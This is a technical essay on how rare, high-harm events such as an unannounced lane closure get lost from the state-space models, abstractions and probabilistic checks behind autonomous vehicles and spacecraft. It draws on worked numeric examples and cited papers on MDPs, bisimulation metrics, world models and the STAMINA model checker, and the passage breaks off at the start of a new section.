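# Rare events left out of the state-space models behind safety-critical AI systems

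## How a problem becomes a state space, and four ways a rare event can drop out

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an inspection satellite, chooses its actions using a model of its surroundings. Engineers build that model by deciding which quantities to include, how finely to divide them, how one situation can turn into another, and how likely each change is. The model's state space is the set of all distinct situations it can represent. People who check the system use the same kind of model. A safety proof covers the states in a model, and a simulator generates its traffic and weather from one.

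Every state-space model leaves out most of the world, usually without harm. A car doesn't need to record the colour of the car in front in order to brake. But leaving out events that are both dangerous and unlikely can be harmful. Including these events makes the model larger, and they almost never matter, so they are easy to leave out. The plan, the proof and the test can then all succeed without accounting for them.

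### A freeway in 4,800 states

For example, the state of a car on a three-lane freeway could consist of its speed (40 steps of 1 metre per second), its lane (3 values) and its distance to the vehicle ahead (40 steps of 5 metres, the last meaning "nothing within range"). That makes 40 × 3 × 40 = 4,800 states. Once a second, the software picks one of five actions: hold speed, accelerate, brake, move left or move right.

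Each action has some probability of leading to each possible new state. Suppose the car is doing 30 metres per second in the middle lane, 50 metres behind a van, and holds its speed. A second later the gap is still 50 metres with probability 0.9, 45 with probability 0.07 and 55 with probability 0.03. (These numbers are invented.) Each outcome also has a penalty, say 1 for a second of delay, 100 for an emergency stop and 10 million for a fatal crash.

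This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Hierarchical State Abstraction Based on Structural Information Principles* (2023) gives the usual definition: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ from state s by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A cost is a negative reward. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and planning means looking for the policy with the lowest expected cost. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past.

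A real car has radar returns and camera images rather than direct access to its state. The partially observed version of the MDP adds these observations, and the software has to act on the history of what it has observed and done. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models of this type, writes the set-up with a safety cost separate from the reward. Software often condenses the history into a belief, which gives each state a probability, such as 0.7 that the gap is 50 metres and 0.3 that it is 45. Fog spreads the belief over more states. But the belief covers only states that the model contains, so a situation without a state gets no probability, whatever the camera records.

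Testers need one thing more. Other drivers, the weather and the noise in the radar are outside the car's control, and the environment model is the probability distribution that a designer or tester assumes for all of them. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call these influences disturbances. They write x for the disturbances in one run, p(x) for their likelihood, f(x) for the sequence of states that results, and ψ for the safety property, for example "never touch another vehicle". The failure probability is then

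P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The probability of failure is the average, weighted by p(x), of a score that is 1 for each run that breaks the property and 0 for every other run. It depends on p as much as on the car. Experts can supply an estimate of p, or an algorithm can learn one from data, but nobody knows the true p. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore treats the environment as an unknown distribution and builds its abstract model from a sample of runs.

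### Why the model has to be small

Three variables gave 4,800 states. Ten variables with 100 values each give 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰, and a computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 3,000 years to visit them all. Ten variables is not many for a road, since the positions and speeds of two neighbouring vehicles, along and across the lane, already take eight. The number of possible test runs grows in the same way with the length of the test, because a failure is a whole trajectory, as Corso and colleagues point out. With five possible disturbances each second, a one-minute test has 5⁶⁰ possible runs, or about 10⁴².

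So engineers shrink the model using an abstraction, which is a mapping φ from a detailed state space to a smaller one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the rewards and transition probabilities of each abstract state as weighted averages over the detailed states that φ maps to it. For some ways of grouping states, theorists have proved bounds on how much reward the resulting policy can lose.

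### Probability and harm together

Low probability alone is a poor test of whether an event is safe to drop. Suppose that on one trip in ten another driver cuts in and forces an emergency stop, with a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 per trip. Suppose also that on one trip in a million the car drives into a crew of road workers, with a loss of 10⁷. The expected loss is again 10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10 per trip. A designer who drops the second event therefore leaves out half of the total expected loss from the two events, even though the second happens on only one trip in a million.

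A rare event is one with a low probability per trip, hour or mile whose harm is still large enough to matter. Equal expected losses do not make two events equivalent. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because this equates a frequent nuisance with a rare disaster. They proposed a list of triplets instead, each made of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* keeps the expected value as its main definition but includes a similar criticism, that one number cannot show whether many small losses or a few large ones produced it. An MDP that minimises expected cost has the same problem, even when it leaves out no events.

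### Four omissions

Suppose a road crew closes the right-hand lane with a slanting row of cones, and a truck and several workers stand behind the cones. The crew has just arrived, no map or warning message covers the closure, and a car meets something like this once in a million trips. The closure can be missing from the car's model in four ways.

**Missing variable.** No variable in the state records the lane closure. In the 4,800-state model, a car doing 30 metres per second in the right lane with no vehicle in range has the same state whether the lane is open or full of cones, and the best action for that state is to hold speed. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this problem for agents trained in simulators. If the simulator lacks a feature of the real world, many real states correspond to one simulated state, which the paper calls a blind spot if the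 agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of them. By this definition, an empty right lane is a blind spot for the freeway car, although holding speed is correct there almost every time. The car also behaves as if the missing variable had the value "open". *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) estimates such implied values from behaviour. In its example, an actor that does not observe colour may act as though every object were green.

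*STORI* (2025), a benchmark for learning agents in random environments, lists missing state variables as a separate class of partial observability from cases where the agent sees the state in another form. An agent that plays a video game from screen images can infer motion by comparing a few frames, but the freeway car could not infer a cone from its speed, lane and distance, even after comparing them for an hour.

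**Merged state.** The detailed model has a variable for the lane's condition, with values such as open, wet and coned off, but the abstraction φ groups "coned off" with "open". A policy built on the groups must treat all members of a group alike. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the policies available after abstraction by this property. Mathematically, dropping a variable is also a grouping. An example in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps only the y coordinate of a position, so all points at the same height become one state. The practical difference is that an engineer can find a merged state by reading φ and checking what is in each group, but has no detailed record to read for a missing variable.

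Pilone and Bucchioni produced a merged state in simulation. In *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026), a spacecraft inspects another object in orbit by moving between 30 fixed viewpoints or drifting without fuel. The state encoding cannot represent positions between the viewpoints, so when the spacecraft drifts, its recorded position remains the last commanded viewpoint. A planner using this encoding computed its next manoeuvre from the wrong position and entered the forbidden zone around the target in 32.5% of episodes. A learning agent was penalised for the collisions in training and could not tell a safe drift from an unsafe one, so it nearly stopped drifting (1.3% of decisions). It used 12.6 metres per second of fuel, compared with 3.4 for a planner that drifted in 63% of its decisions. The needed information was available, and a safety filter that used the actual distance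 and closing speed reduced violations to zero in 2,000 episodes.

The comparison is limited because a collision in every third episode is not a rare event. The learning agent changed its behavior because it was penalized repeatedly. With one collision in a million episodes, it would very probably have kept drifting.

In learned models, training determines what the internal state retains, so nobody writes φ down. Wang and colleagues warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something needed to choose the safe action. Pilone and Bucchioni found a similar loss of information, about fuel rather than safety. Their agent's learned model of the environment had discarded almost all information about fuel use, and cutting the thrust by 72% barely changed the returns it predicted.

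Merging states can also break the Markov condition. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which state 2a leads to state 3 and state 2b leads to state 4. Once 2a and 2b are grouped, you need the history to tell whether 3 or 4 comes next. On the freeway, that history would be a "road work ahead" sign passed ten seconds ago, which a policy that depends only on the current group does not use.

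**Cut state.** This time the model has a separate state for "coned off", but that state is later removed or given probability zero. An engineer may delete every state whose probability is below a threshold of, say, 10⁻⁵ per trip. The zero can also come from the data. If the probabilities are estimated from the logs of 100,000 trips, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per trip has about a 90% chance of never appearing, in which case its estimated frequency is zero. The assumed cost of the event then makes no difference, because zero times ten million is zero. New evidence can't raise the probability either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, and a prior of zero stays at zero.

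Critics of nuclear risk studies raised a related objection, that the studies might miss scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and using evidence to argue about its probability. The total then accounts for unlisted scenarios, but this gives a planner little to work with because "other" has no transitions and no best action.

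**Excluded condition.** The last way is to state that the event will not happen. "The car operates only where there are no roadworks" is a limit that a manufacturer might include in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. "Every obstacle on the road is a vehicle" is a modelling assumption with the same effect. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that if the model satisfies a guarantee and the assumptions hold for the real system in its real environment, then the real system also satisfies the guarantee. When a rare event breaks an assumption, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer applies to the car.

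A tester can check an assumption that is written down. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and sorted them by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels they assigned, while sensing and perception together accounted for only 8.5%. They interpret the low figure as a sign that authors take reliable sensing for granted. That seems right, though a count of written assumptions is only indirect evidence of unwritten ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) explicitly assumes that the current environment condition and the discrete state fully determine the distribution of the perception system's estimates. For the freeway car, this would mean that the camera's errors have the same distribution in all situations within one 5-metre step, whether or not cones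 are in view.

### Omission and misjudgement

A car can also drive through the cones when its model includes "coned off" as a state with a sensible probability. The camera software might classify the cones as litter. Or it might recognise the closure, but the car drives on because someone has set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 50, half the penalty for an emergency stop. Both are cases of misjudgement, in which the model represents the event but the system misclassifies it or gives it the wrong penalty. A better detector or a corrected penalty can fix a misjudgement, whereas an omission needs a new variable, a finer grouping, a restored state or a wider scope.

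Damodaran and Rowe (2019), in *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that a controller can misjudge its situation even when its model is complete and correct. In their example, a tampered sensor reports that an elevator has gone up one floor when it has gone down one. The controller's model already includes both moves, so adding states would not help.

An omission and a misjudgement can look identical from outside. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* tried to infer from an actor's behaviour which features its representation lacked. When the actor chose 30% of its actions at random, a version of the method without a term for noise attributed the random errors to blind spots that did not exist. An investigator who sees only a car among scattered cones could make a similar mistake. The fault is an omission if the software's list of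 object types has no cone, but a misjudgement if the list includes "cone" and the detector labelled the cones "litter". Only the design documents and internal logs can show which occurred.

### A safe model of an unsafe system

Damodaran and Rowe compare the model that a controller uses with a hypothetical "ground truth" model containing every state and transition that can occur. They call the controller's model incorrect if it includes states or transitions that cannot occur, and incomplete if it omits some that can. Incompleteness is much worse for safety, because when states are missing, a property can hold throughout the model but fail in the real world. Extra states make a guarantee harder to prove, but a guarantee that covers them will typically still hold without them.

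Their elevator model has two states, running with the door closed and stopped with the door open. It has no state for "door open, motor on" because the designers assumed that combination was impossible. The property "the elevator never moves with its door open" is therefore true in every state of the model, but in the real elevator a fault or an attack can still start the motor with the door open. The freeway car's model has the same problem. A checking program can go through all 4,800 states and correctly report that none violates the property "never enter a closed lane above 5 metres per second", because none contains a closed lane.

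A missing state is not necessarily dangerous, as Damodaran and Rowe also note. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) observes that risk models often label only parts of the state space as safe or dangerous. Engineers can then permit the unlabelled states until analysis shows them to be dangerous, or forbid them until analysis shows them to be safe. Gleirscher uses the permissive rule because the strict one can be too restrictive. For example, a car that followed the strict rule would stop for every unfamiliar object. Neither rule can be applied to a state that is missing from the model.

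Simulation has the same limit. If the environment model contains no lane closures, the car might complete a hundred million simulated trips without a failure, and the usual 95% confidence bound on its failure probability would be 3 in 100 million. On the real freeway, the car meets a closure once in a million trips and drives into it, so its failure rate is more than thirty times that bound. Another hundred million simulated trips would lower the bound further but still include no closures.

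## Grouping states, and what happens to the rare ones in a group

Planners group states to make a problem small enough to solve, and the resulting policy must choose the same action for every state in a group. A dangerous state grouped with ordinary ones therefore gets whatever action suits the group as a whole. The harm depends on how the planner combines the states' costs and how much their values differed before grouping.

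### From detailed states to groups and back

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* formally sets out the standard procedure, which has four steps. An engineer first assigns each detailed state to exactly one group. In the freeway example, replacing the 40 distance steps with "near", "middle" and "far" would turn 4,800 states into 40 × 3 × 3 = 360 groups.

Each group then needs its own reward (or cost) and its own transition probabilities. The engineer gives every detailed state s a weight ω(s), with the weights in each group adding up to 1, and takes weighted averages over the states s in group c:

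R(c, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a)

P(c′ | c, a) = Σ ω(s) P(c′ | s, a)

Here P(c′ | s, a) is the chance that action a takes the car from s to any state in group c′. Next, a planning algorithm solves the small problem as if the groups were ordinary states. Finally, on the road, the car works out which group its current state belongs to and takes the action the solution assigns to that group.

Deleting a variable also groups states, since it merges all those that differ only in that variable. Often this does no harm. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that keeps only the y coordinate of an agent in a tiled hallway. The agent just has to reach the far end, so its sideways position doesn't affect which action is best. If a single tile had a hole in it, the sideways position would determine the best action in the row just before the hole, but would still not matter anywhere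 else.

When the variable was never in the model, states that differ only in that variable are still grouped, but nobody chooses their weights. The weights come from the same source as the transition probabilities, usually driving logs, which contain each condition about as often as it occurred.

Some algorithms search for variables that a planner can safely ignore. The same thesis describes a method by Jong and Stone that uses statistical tests to find them. Such a test can only detect a variable's effect if the variable changes in the data. If the logs contain no lane closures, which is likely because closures are so rare, the lane's condition is always "open" and appears to make no difference.

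### Stop or go

Suppose that out of every 10,000 visits to a group, 9,999 are to ordinary states and one is to a dangerous state. Stopping costs 1 in any state. Going costs nothing in an ordinary state and 5,000 in the dangerous one. Weighted by visits, the average cost of going is

(9,999 × 0 + 1 × 5,000) / 10,000 = 0.5

The expected cost of going is half the cost of stopping, so the policy always goes. If the dangerous state were in its own group, the policy would stop only there, and the expected cost would be 1/10,000 = 0.0001 per visit.

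| Rule | Average cost per visit | Cost on the dangerous visit |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Always stop | 1 | 1 |
| Stop only in the dangerous state | 0.0001 | 1 |

The planner's arithmetic was correct. It included the full 5,000 at the right probability and chose the better of the two rules available to it. The third rule's loss is 1/5,000 of the first's, but a planner can use it only if it can distinguish the two kinds of state.

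Raising the penalty doesn't fix this. Once the penalty for the dangerous state exceeds 10,000, the average penalty for going exceeds 1 and the policy stops on every visit. That is safe, but the total penalty is 10,000 times that of the third rule, and nobody would want a car that brakes for every empty lane. Pilone and Bucchioni's satellite agent behaved similarly when it nearly stopped drifting.

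Changing the weights only switches the policy between always stopping and always going. The experiments in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* gave every detailed state in a group equal weight, as did Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. If a group has one ordinary state and one dangerous state, equal weights put the average cost of going at 2,500, and the policy always stops. With 9,999 ordinary states and one dangerous one, the average is 0.5 again, and the policy always goes. So the dangerous state's influence depends on how finely someone happened to divide the ordinary ones.

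In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) choose one state to represent each group and give the others its rewards and transitions. If the representative is the dangerous state, going costs 5,000 for every state in the group, but if it is an ordinary state, going costs 0 and the 5,000 disappears from the small model.

Another option is to keep the range of the members' values instead of an average. Givan and colleagues developed a planning method for such "bounded" MDPs, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes in its survey of earlier work. For the stop-or-go group, the range would be 0 to 5,000, and a planner that considered only the worst case would always stop. But the range would show the engineer that something in the group is very different from the rest, which an average of 0.5 does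 not.

The size of the loss also depends on how you measure it. Merging the states adds a loss of 0.4999 per visit on average, but 4,999 on the dangerous visit. The thesis uses both an average over starting states and a maximum over all states. A rare state hardly affects the average. The theorems below limit the maximum, so they cover rare states, but they hold only under demanding conditions.

### How close the values have to be

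The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that any two states in the same group have optimal action values within ε of each other, for every action. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* proves that the policy from the small problem then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the detailed problem, whichever state it starts from. The proof is for a finite MDP with a discount factor γ below 1, and the weights can be anything that adds up to 1 in each group. The paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The formula also holds in other units if ε and the loss use the same ones, because multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies both sides.

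Averaging within groups introduces error at the current step and every later one, so the small model's action values can be off by up to ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in the small model can then be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount, because its estimated value may be too high and the best action's too low. The policy can lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

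The condition has to hold for every action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* cites a result by Li, Walsh and Littman that grouping states only because they share the same best action can lose the optimal policy.

The stop-or-go group fails the condition for any useful ε. Going is worth 0 in the ordinary states and −5,000 in the dangerous one, so ε would have to be 5,000. If you treat the example as a single decision with γ = 0, the bound allows a loss of 10,000, and the actual loss in the dangerous state is 4,999. The theorem holds, but its only use to an engineer here is as a warning not to form the group.

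With γ = 0.99 for the freeway car, which decides once a second, the bound becomes 2ε/0.01² = 20,000ε. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the penalty for a second's delay, ε must be at most 0.00005. A fatal crash has a penalty of 10 million, so two states in the same group could differ in their chance of an immediate crash by no more than 5 × 10⁻¹². Nobody can estimate a crash probability that precisely. The bound describes the worst case, and most groupings lose far less, but the theorem can't show that a particular grouping does, so that assurance has to come from other evidence.

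The experiments in the paper show how loose the bound can be, but they provide little evidence about disasters. They used γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy could get a total reward above 20, and the bound became uninformative at ε = 0.025. In one test problem, Minefield, a robot moves around a grid of 40 cells that contains five randomly placed mines. Grouping reduced the number of states while the policy stayed very nearly optimal. But the penalty for stepping on a mine is small, since the robot gets a reward of 0 instead of the 0.2 it gets for an ordinary move. In Taxi, where the agent gets a reward only for delivering a passenger, performance held up under light grouping, then fell sharply once the groups had lost information needed to reach the goal. Taxi is closer to the road crew example, because losing a single distinction ruins the outcome.

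Applying the theorem is also circular. To check whether two states have similar optimal action values, an engineer needs those values, and the experimenters got them by solving the detailed problem first. They did this to illustrate what was possible, and they expect that in practice a planner could estimate similarity without a full solution. For a rare state, though, that estimate would be based on data in which the state hardly appears.

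### Bisimulation

We can also compare states without knowing their optimal values, by looking at their immediate rewards and where they lead. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but an algorithm can find the groups by starting with all states in one group and splitting any group whose members differ in these rewards or probabilities, until no group needs splitting. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values, so merging them loses nothing.

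Exact bisimulation is usually too strict to be useful. Ferns and colleagues give an example with two states that differ only in their probability of reaching a third state, which gives a reward. If the reward is tiny and the two probabilities are almost equal, merging the states looks safe, but they are not bisimilar. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so an engineer who required exact bisimulation would merge very few states.

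Ferns and colleagues therefore define a bisimulation metric, which measures how far two states are from being bisimilar:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T K(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

The constants c_R and c_T weight rewards and transitions, for example 1 − γ and γ. K is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. The metric bounds the difference in optimal value, since c_R |V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′), where V*(s) is the value of the best action in s.

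Two states can have similar transition probabilities and still be unsafe to merge, because a rare outcome can have a very high cost. Suppose two states lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, except that in one of them the car has an extra 10⁻⁶ chance of a crash with a cost of 10⁷. The total variation distance, which compares probabilities without regard to what the outcomes are, is only 10⁻⁶. But the expected costs differ by 10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10, as much as ten seconds of delay. The Kantorovich distance reflects this difference because it weights each shift in probability by how far apart the outcomes are, and a crash is far from the other outcomes.

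Someone still has to choose a tolerance, and the scale of the rewards makes this harder. Ferns and colleagues also scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If a fatal crash counts as 1, an emergency stop counts as 0.00001 and the difference of 10 shrinks to a millionth. A tolerance of 0.001 in value then corresponds to 10,000 seconds of delay, even though it sounds strict.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* also has a bound for states whose rewards and transition probabilities agree to within ε. Unlike the bound for action values, it grows with the number of states, because many small differences in probability can add up. Taïga and colleagues found a mistake in its proof, and according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, their version improves the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Even with that improvement, for 4,800 groups and γ = 0.99 the bound is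 uninformative unless the probabilities agree to within about one in a million, which is roughly the probability of the rare event itself.

### Recent bounds

A recent metric from Tao and colleagues compares states in two different MDPs, so it can directly measure the distance between a detailed model and its grouped version. If no state is further than σ from its group's representative, the grouped model's optimal values are off by at most σ/(1 − γ), half the earlier bound. In tests on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states, the new bounds were much closer to the true errors than the old ones.

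They also suggest using the metric to predict how well a policy from a simulator will work in the real world. Their bound on the loss depends on the largest distance between any real state and the simulated state that stands in for it. In principle, this accounts for the road crew, because if the simulator has no lane closures, the real closure is far from every simulated state and the bound is large. But to calculate that distance, someone has to know that the closure exists and how it affects a car.

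Learning the distances from samples is impractical with a general-purpose method. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples of each state and action are sufficient to estimate them. With 4,800 states, γ = 0.99, rewards that differ by up to 10⁷, an allowed error of 10 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁷ samples of each. This number is sufficient but not a minimum, and a method designed for a particular problem could need far fewer.

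*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) removes the discount factor. Discounting is awkward for safety because it makes later harm count for less. With γ = 0.99 per second, a crash five minutes from now has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A designer who cares about the whole trip would rather add up all harm until arrival at full weight.

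Without discounting, the usual construction of the metric can have many solutions, so Zurek and colleagues define the distance between two states by a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action in it. A matcher then chooses an action in the other state and decides how to pair the random outcomes of the two actions. The challenger scores the difference in immediate reward, and play continues from the new pair of states. The distance is the challenger's total score when both play optimally. Two states that never stop producing different rewards can be infinitely far apart, and they give conditions that rule this out.

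For problems that end, such as a trip, the resulting policy loses at most 19KTε. ε is the most that optimal values, or the values of matching actions, can differ within a group. T is the policy's longest expected time to finish from any starting state, and K is the number of planning steps needed to halve an error in the grouped model. With a half-hour trip (T = 1,800 seconds) and an invented K of 1,000, the bound is about 3.4 × 10⁷ε. Keeping the loss below one second of delay would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is even stricter than in the discounted case. For discounted problems, the paper's bound is 10ε/(1 − γ)², which is five times the older one but applies more widely, for instance when "move left" in one state corresponds to "move right" in another.

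These papers give an engineer better ways to check a grouping when the detailed model is available, but none of them helps with a lane closure that the model leaves out.

### Groups that come from training

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent will observe next. Some developers use world models to generate test scenes, and an agent can also use one to plan. The network compresses each camera image, together with some history, into a short list of numbers called a code, and predicts from that code. Situations with the same code form a group.

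Training on average prediction error retains whatever reduces that average most. Suppose that recording the texture of the asphalt reduces the error by 0.01 in every frame. Recording traffic cones reduces it by 10, but only in one frame in a million, so the average reduction is 0.00001. If the code has room for just one of the two, training will favour the asphalt, which improves the average a thousand times more. The error measure takes no account of the fact that cones should make a car brake and asphalt texture should not. (The numbers are invented, but any objective that averages over frames has this property.)

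*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for driving. Its main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. The most likely future is a clear crossing, but whether accelerating is defensible can depend on a pedestrian who might step out from behind an obstacle. The paper also describes two futures with similar images and similar short-term paths, but in one of them a guardrail and a neighbouring vehicle leave no room to swerve. A measure of image quality would rate a model that confused the two almost as highly as one that distinguished them.

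Ma and colleagues argue that adding a risk score on top of an unchanged world model comes too late, because later scoring can't reliably reconstruct what the learned state has left out. Suppose the open lane and the closed lane produce the same code. Any score calculated from the code is then the same for both, and the best possible score is the average risk. If that score puts the chance of a closure at one in a million, closures will turn up about once in a million times, so over many trips it would be perfectly calibrated. It would still give the car no reason to brake at the cones, and better calibration can't help because the score is already correct for the group.

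The camera image still contains the cones, so a separate detector can find them there. Pilone and Bucchioni's safety filter succeeded in a similar way, by using the satellite's actual distance and closing speed instead of the faulty position code.

Ma and colleagues would rather change what the model learns. They propose adding terms to the prediction error during training for the value of a situation, its risk margin and the chance of recovery, each with an adjustable weight. In the asphalt example, errors about cones would need to count more than a thousand times as much before the place in the code went to cones. Developers can also train the model on rare events more often than they occur, but Ma and colleagues point out that they then have to correct its probabilities. If dangerous visits made up one in ten of the training examples in the stop-or-go problem, an uncorrected planner that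 still couldn't distinguish the states would calculate an average cost of 500 for going and always stop.

They also suggest a test for whether a possible future matters, which is to remove it from the model, reassign its probability, and see whether the ranking of actions changes. The test is sensible, but it can fail on states that are already merged. Removing the dangerous state from the stop-or-go group lowers the average cost of going from 0.5 to 0, while the cost of stopping stays at 1. Going ranks first with or without the dangerous state, so by this test the state appears not to matter. The tester would have to separate the states before running the test, which requires knowing that the group contains states that need separating.

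The training proposal also depends on what people already know. Its risk and recovery terms need targets, which Ma and colleagues would take from expert drivers, traffic-risk measures, simulations or records of interventions. If none of these includes a lane closure, the extra terms won't train the model to distinguish cones from open road, however large their weights are.

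## Cutting off unlikely states, and proving bounds on what was cut

Deleting unlikely states is sometimes the only way to make a model small enough to check. It is less dangerous if the checking program adds up the probability it has removed, because that total limits how wrong the answer can be.

### Exploring only the likely part

Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance that a model breaks a safety requirement. Once a policy has settled the car's action in every state, only chance decides which state comes next. Let Pₙ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within n steps. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe. For any other state, P₀(s) = 0 and

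Pₙ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) Pₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A program starts with n = 1 and works upwards. It draws no random samples, so a failure with a chance of one in a billion counts for exactly that much.

The usual version of this method keeps the whole state space in memory, as Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues explain in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a survey of current programs. Some models are too large for that, and others are infinite, such as a model of a queue with no maximum length.

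*STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a program of the same name that builds only the likely part of a model. The program gives the initial state a value of 1 and divides this among the next states in proportion to their transition probabilities. It continues only from states whose value reaches a chosen threshold.

In their small example, the threshold is 0.25. The initial state x0 leads to x1 with probability 0.8 and to x4 with probability 0.2, so the program continues from x1 and stops at x4. From x1 it finds x2 and x5, and only x5 has a value of at least 0.25. From x5 it finds x6 and x9, which are both below 0.25, so exploration ends. The program has generated seven states and stopped at x2, x4, x6 and x9. If it finds another route to one of these four during the search, it adds that route's contribution to the state's value and resumes exploring there if the new value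 reaches the threshold.

Finally, the program connects the four states at the edge to one extra absorbing state, which has no exit. This state stands for everything the program did not explore, and it collects the probability of all runs that leave the explored part.

### A lower and an upper bound

A run that leaves the explored part may or may not fail afterwards. The failure probability is therefore the sum of two terms:

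P(failure) = P(fails before leaving) + P(leaves, then fails)

The program can calculate the first term because it needs only explored states. The second term is unknown, but it can't be negative and it can't exceed the probability of leaving, which is the probability in the absorbing state at the end of the period. This gives

P_min = P(fails before leaving)

P_max = P_min + P(absorbed)

Counting every run lost to the cutoff as safe gives a lower bound on the model's true failure probability, and counting every one as a failure gives an upper bound.

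Neupane and colleagues tested the program on a genetic toggle switch, a bacterial gene circuit that can be "off" or "on". It starts in the off state, with 60 molecules of the protein LacI and none of the protein TetR. It counts as on when LacI is below 20 and TetR is above 40. Without the chemical that turns it on, the circuit should stay off, so switching on within 2,100 seconds (roughly one cell cycle) is a failure.

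With a threshold of 10⁻³, the program could only bound the full model's failure probability between 0 and 0.6975. The truncated model contained no run that reached the failure, so a program that discarded the absorbed probability would have reported a risk of zero. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the program needed 4,820 states and put the probability between 0.0131 and 0.0136.

Stopping the search too early can also produce a lower bound of zero for an event that is almost certain. In a second experiment, Neupane and colleagues supplied the chemical and asked how likely the circuit was to switch on in time. The first bounds were 0 and 0.9997, and the final ones were 0.99174 and 0.99180.

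A threshold of one in a thousand can lose 70% of the probability because it applies to each state separately, and the losses add up over many states and many steps. Suppose a freeway had 1,000 different kinds of obstruction, each with a chance of one in a million per trip. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ would remove all of them from the model, although the car would meet one about once in a thousand trips.

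The absorbed probability also has to be smaller when the possible harm is greater. If a fatal crash carries a penalty of 10 million, an absorbed probability of 10⁻⁶ per trip could raise the expected penalty per trip by as much as 10. To keep this uncertainty below 0.1, the absorbed probability would have to be below 10⁻⁸.

### Deciding where to explore further

When the bounds are too far apart, STAMINA lowers the threshold (by a factor of 1,000 in the published experiments) and explores further. It stops when the gap is smaller than a chosen precision, or after a maximum number of rounds. It can also stop early if the question is only whether the risk is below some limit. For a limit of 2%, bounds of 1.31% and 1.36% are enough to show that the risk is below it, but bounds of 0 and 70% are too far apart to tell.

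From the second round on, the program uses the safety property to decide where to stop exploring. It stops at an unsafe state because nothing that happens afterwards can change the result. It also stops where the run can no longer satisfy the property being checked. For a car, it could stop at a crash or a safe arrival. In the experiment where the circuit was supposed to switch on, this reduced the state space by almost 20% without loss of precision.

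The program uses the property to determine where it can stop, but it still chooses which of the remaining states to explore by their probability. A rare route to a crash therefore stays outside the model until the threshold is low enough. Importance splitting, a sampling method, instead steers simulated runs towards failure.

An older program, INFAMY, instead stops after a fixed number of steps from the initial state. It usually has to build many more states. For a model of a server that visits 20 stations in turn, INFAMY built 31 million states and STAMINA built 113,000. But cutting by distance has an advantage for rare hazards near the initial state. If the car had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the road crew on its next move, INFAMY would explore that state at once, whereas STAMINA would need a threshold of one in a million or less.

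Neupane and colleagues used a precision of 0.001 throughout. That is good enough for the toggle switch, but if a car fails on one trip in a million, bounds of 0 and 0.0009 would meet that precision. Useful bounds for the car would need to be much less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that STAMINA takes longer to compute narrower bounds.

### The earlier method from chemistry

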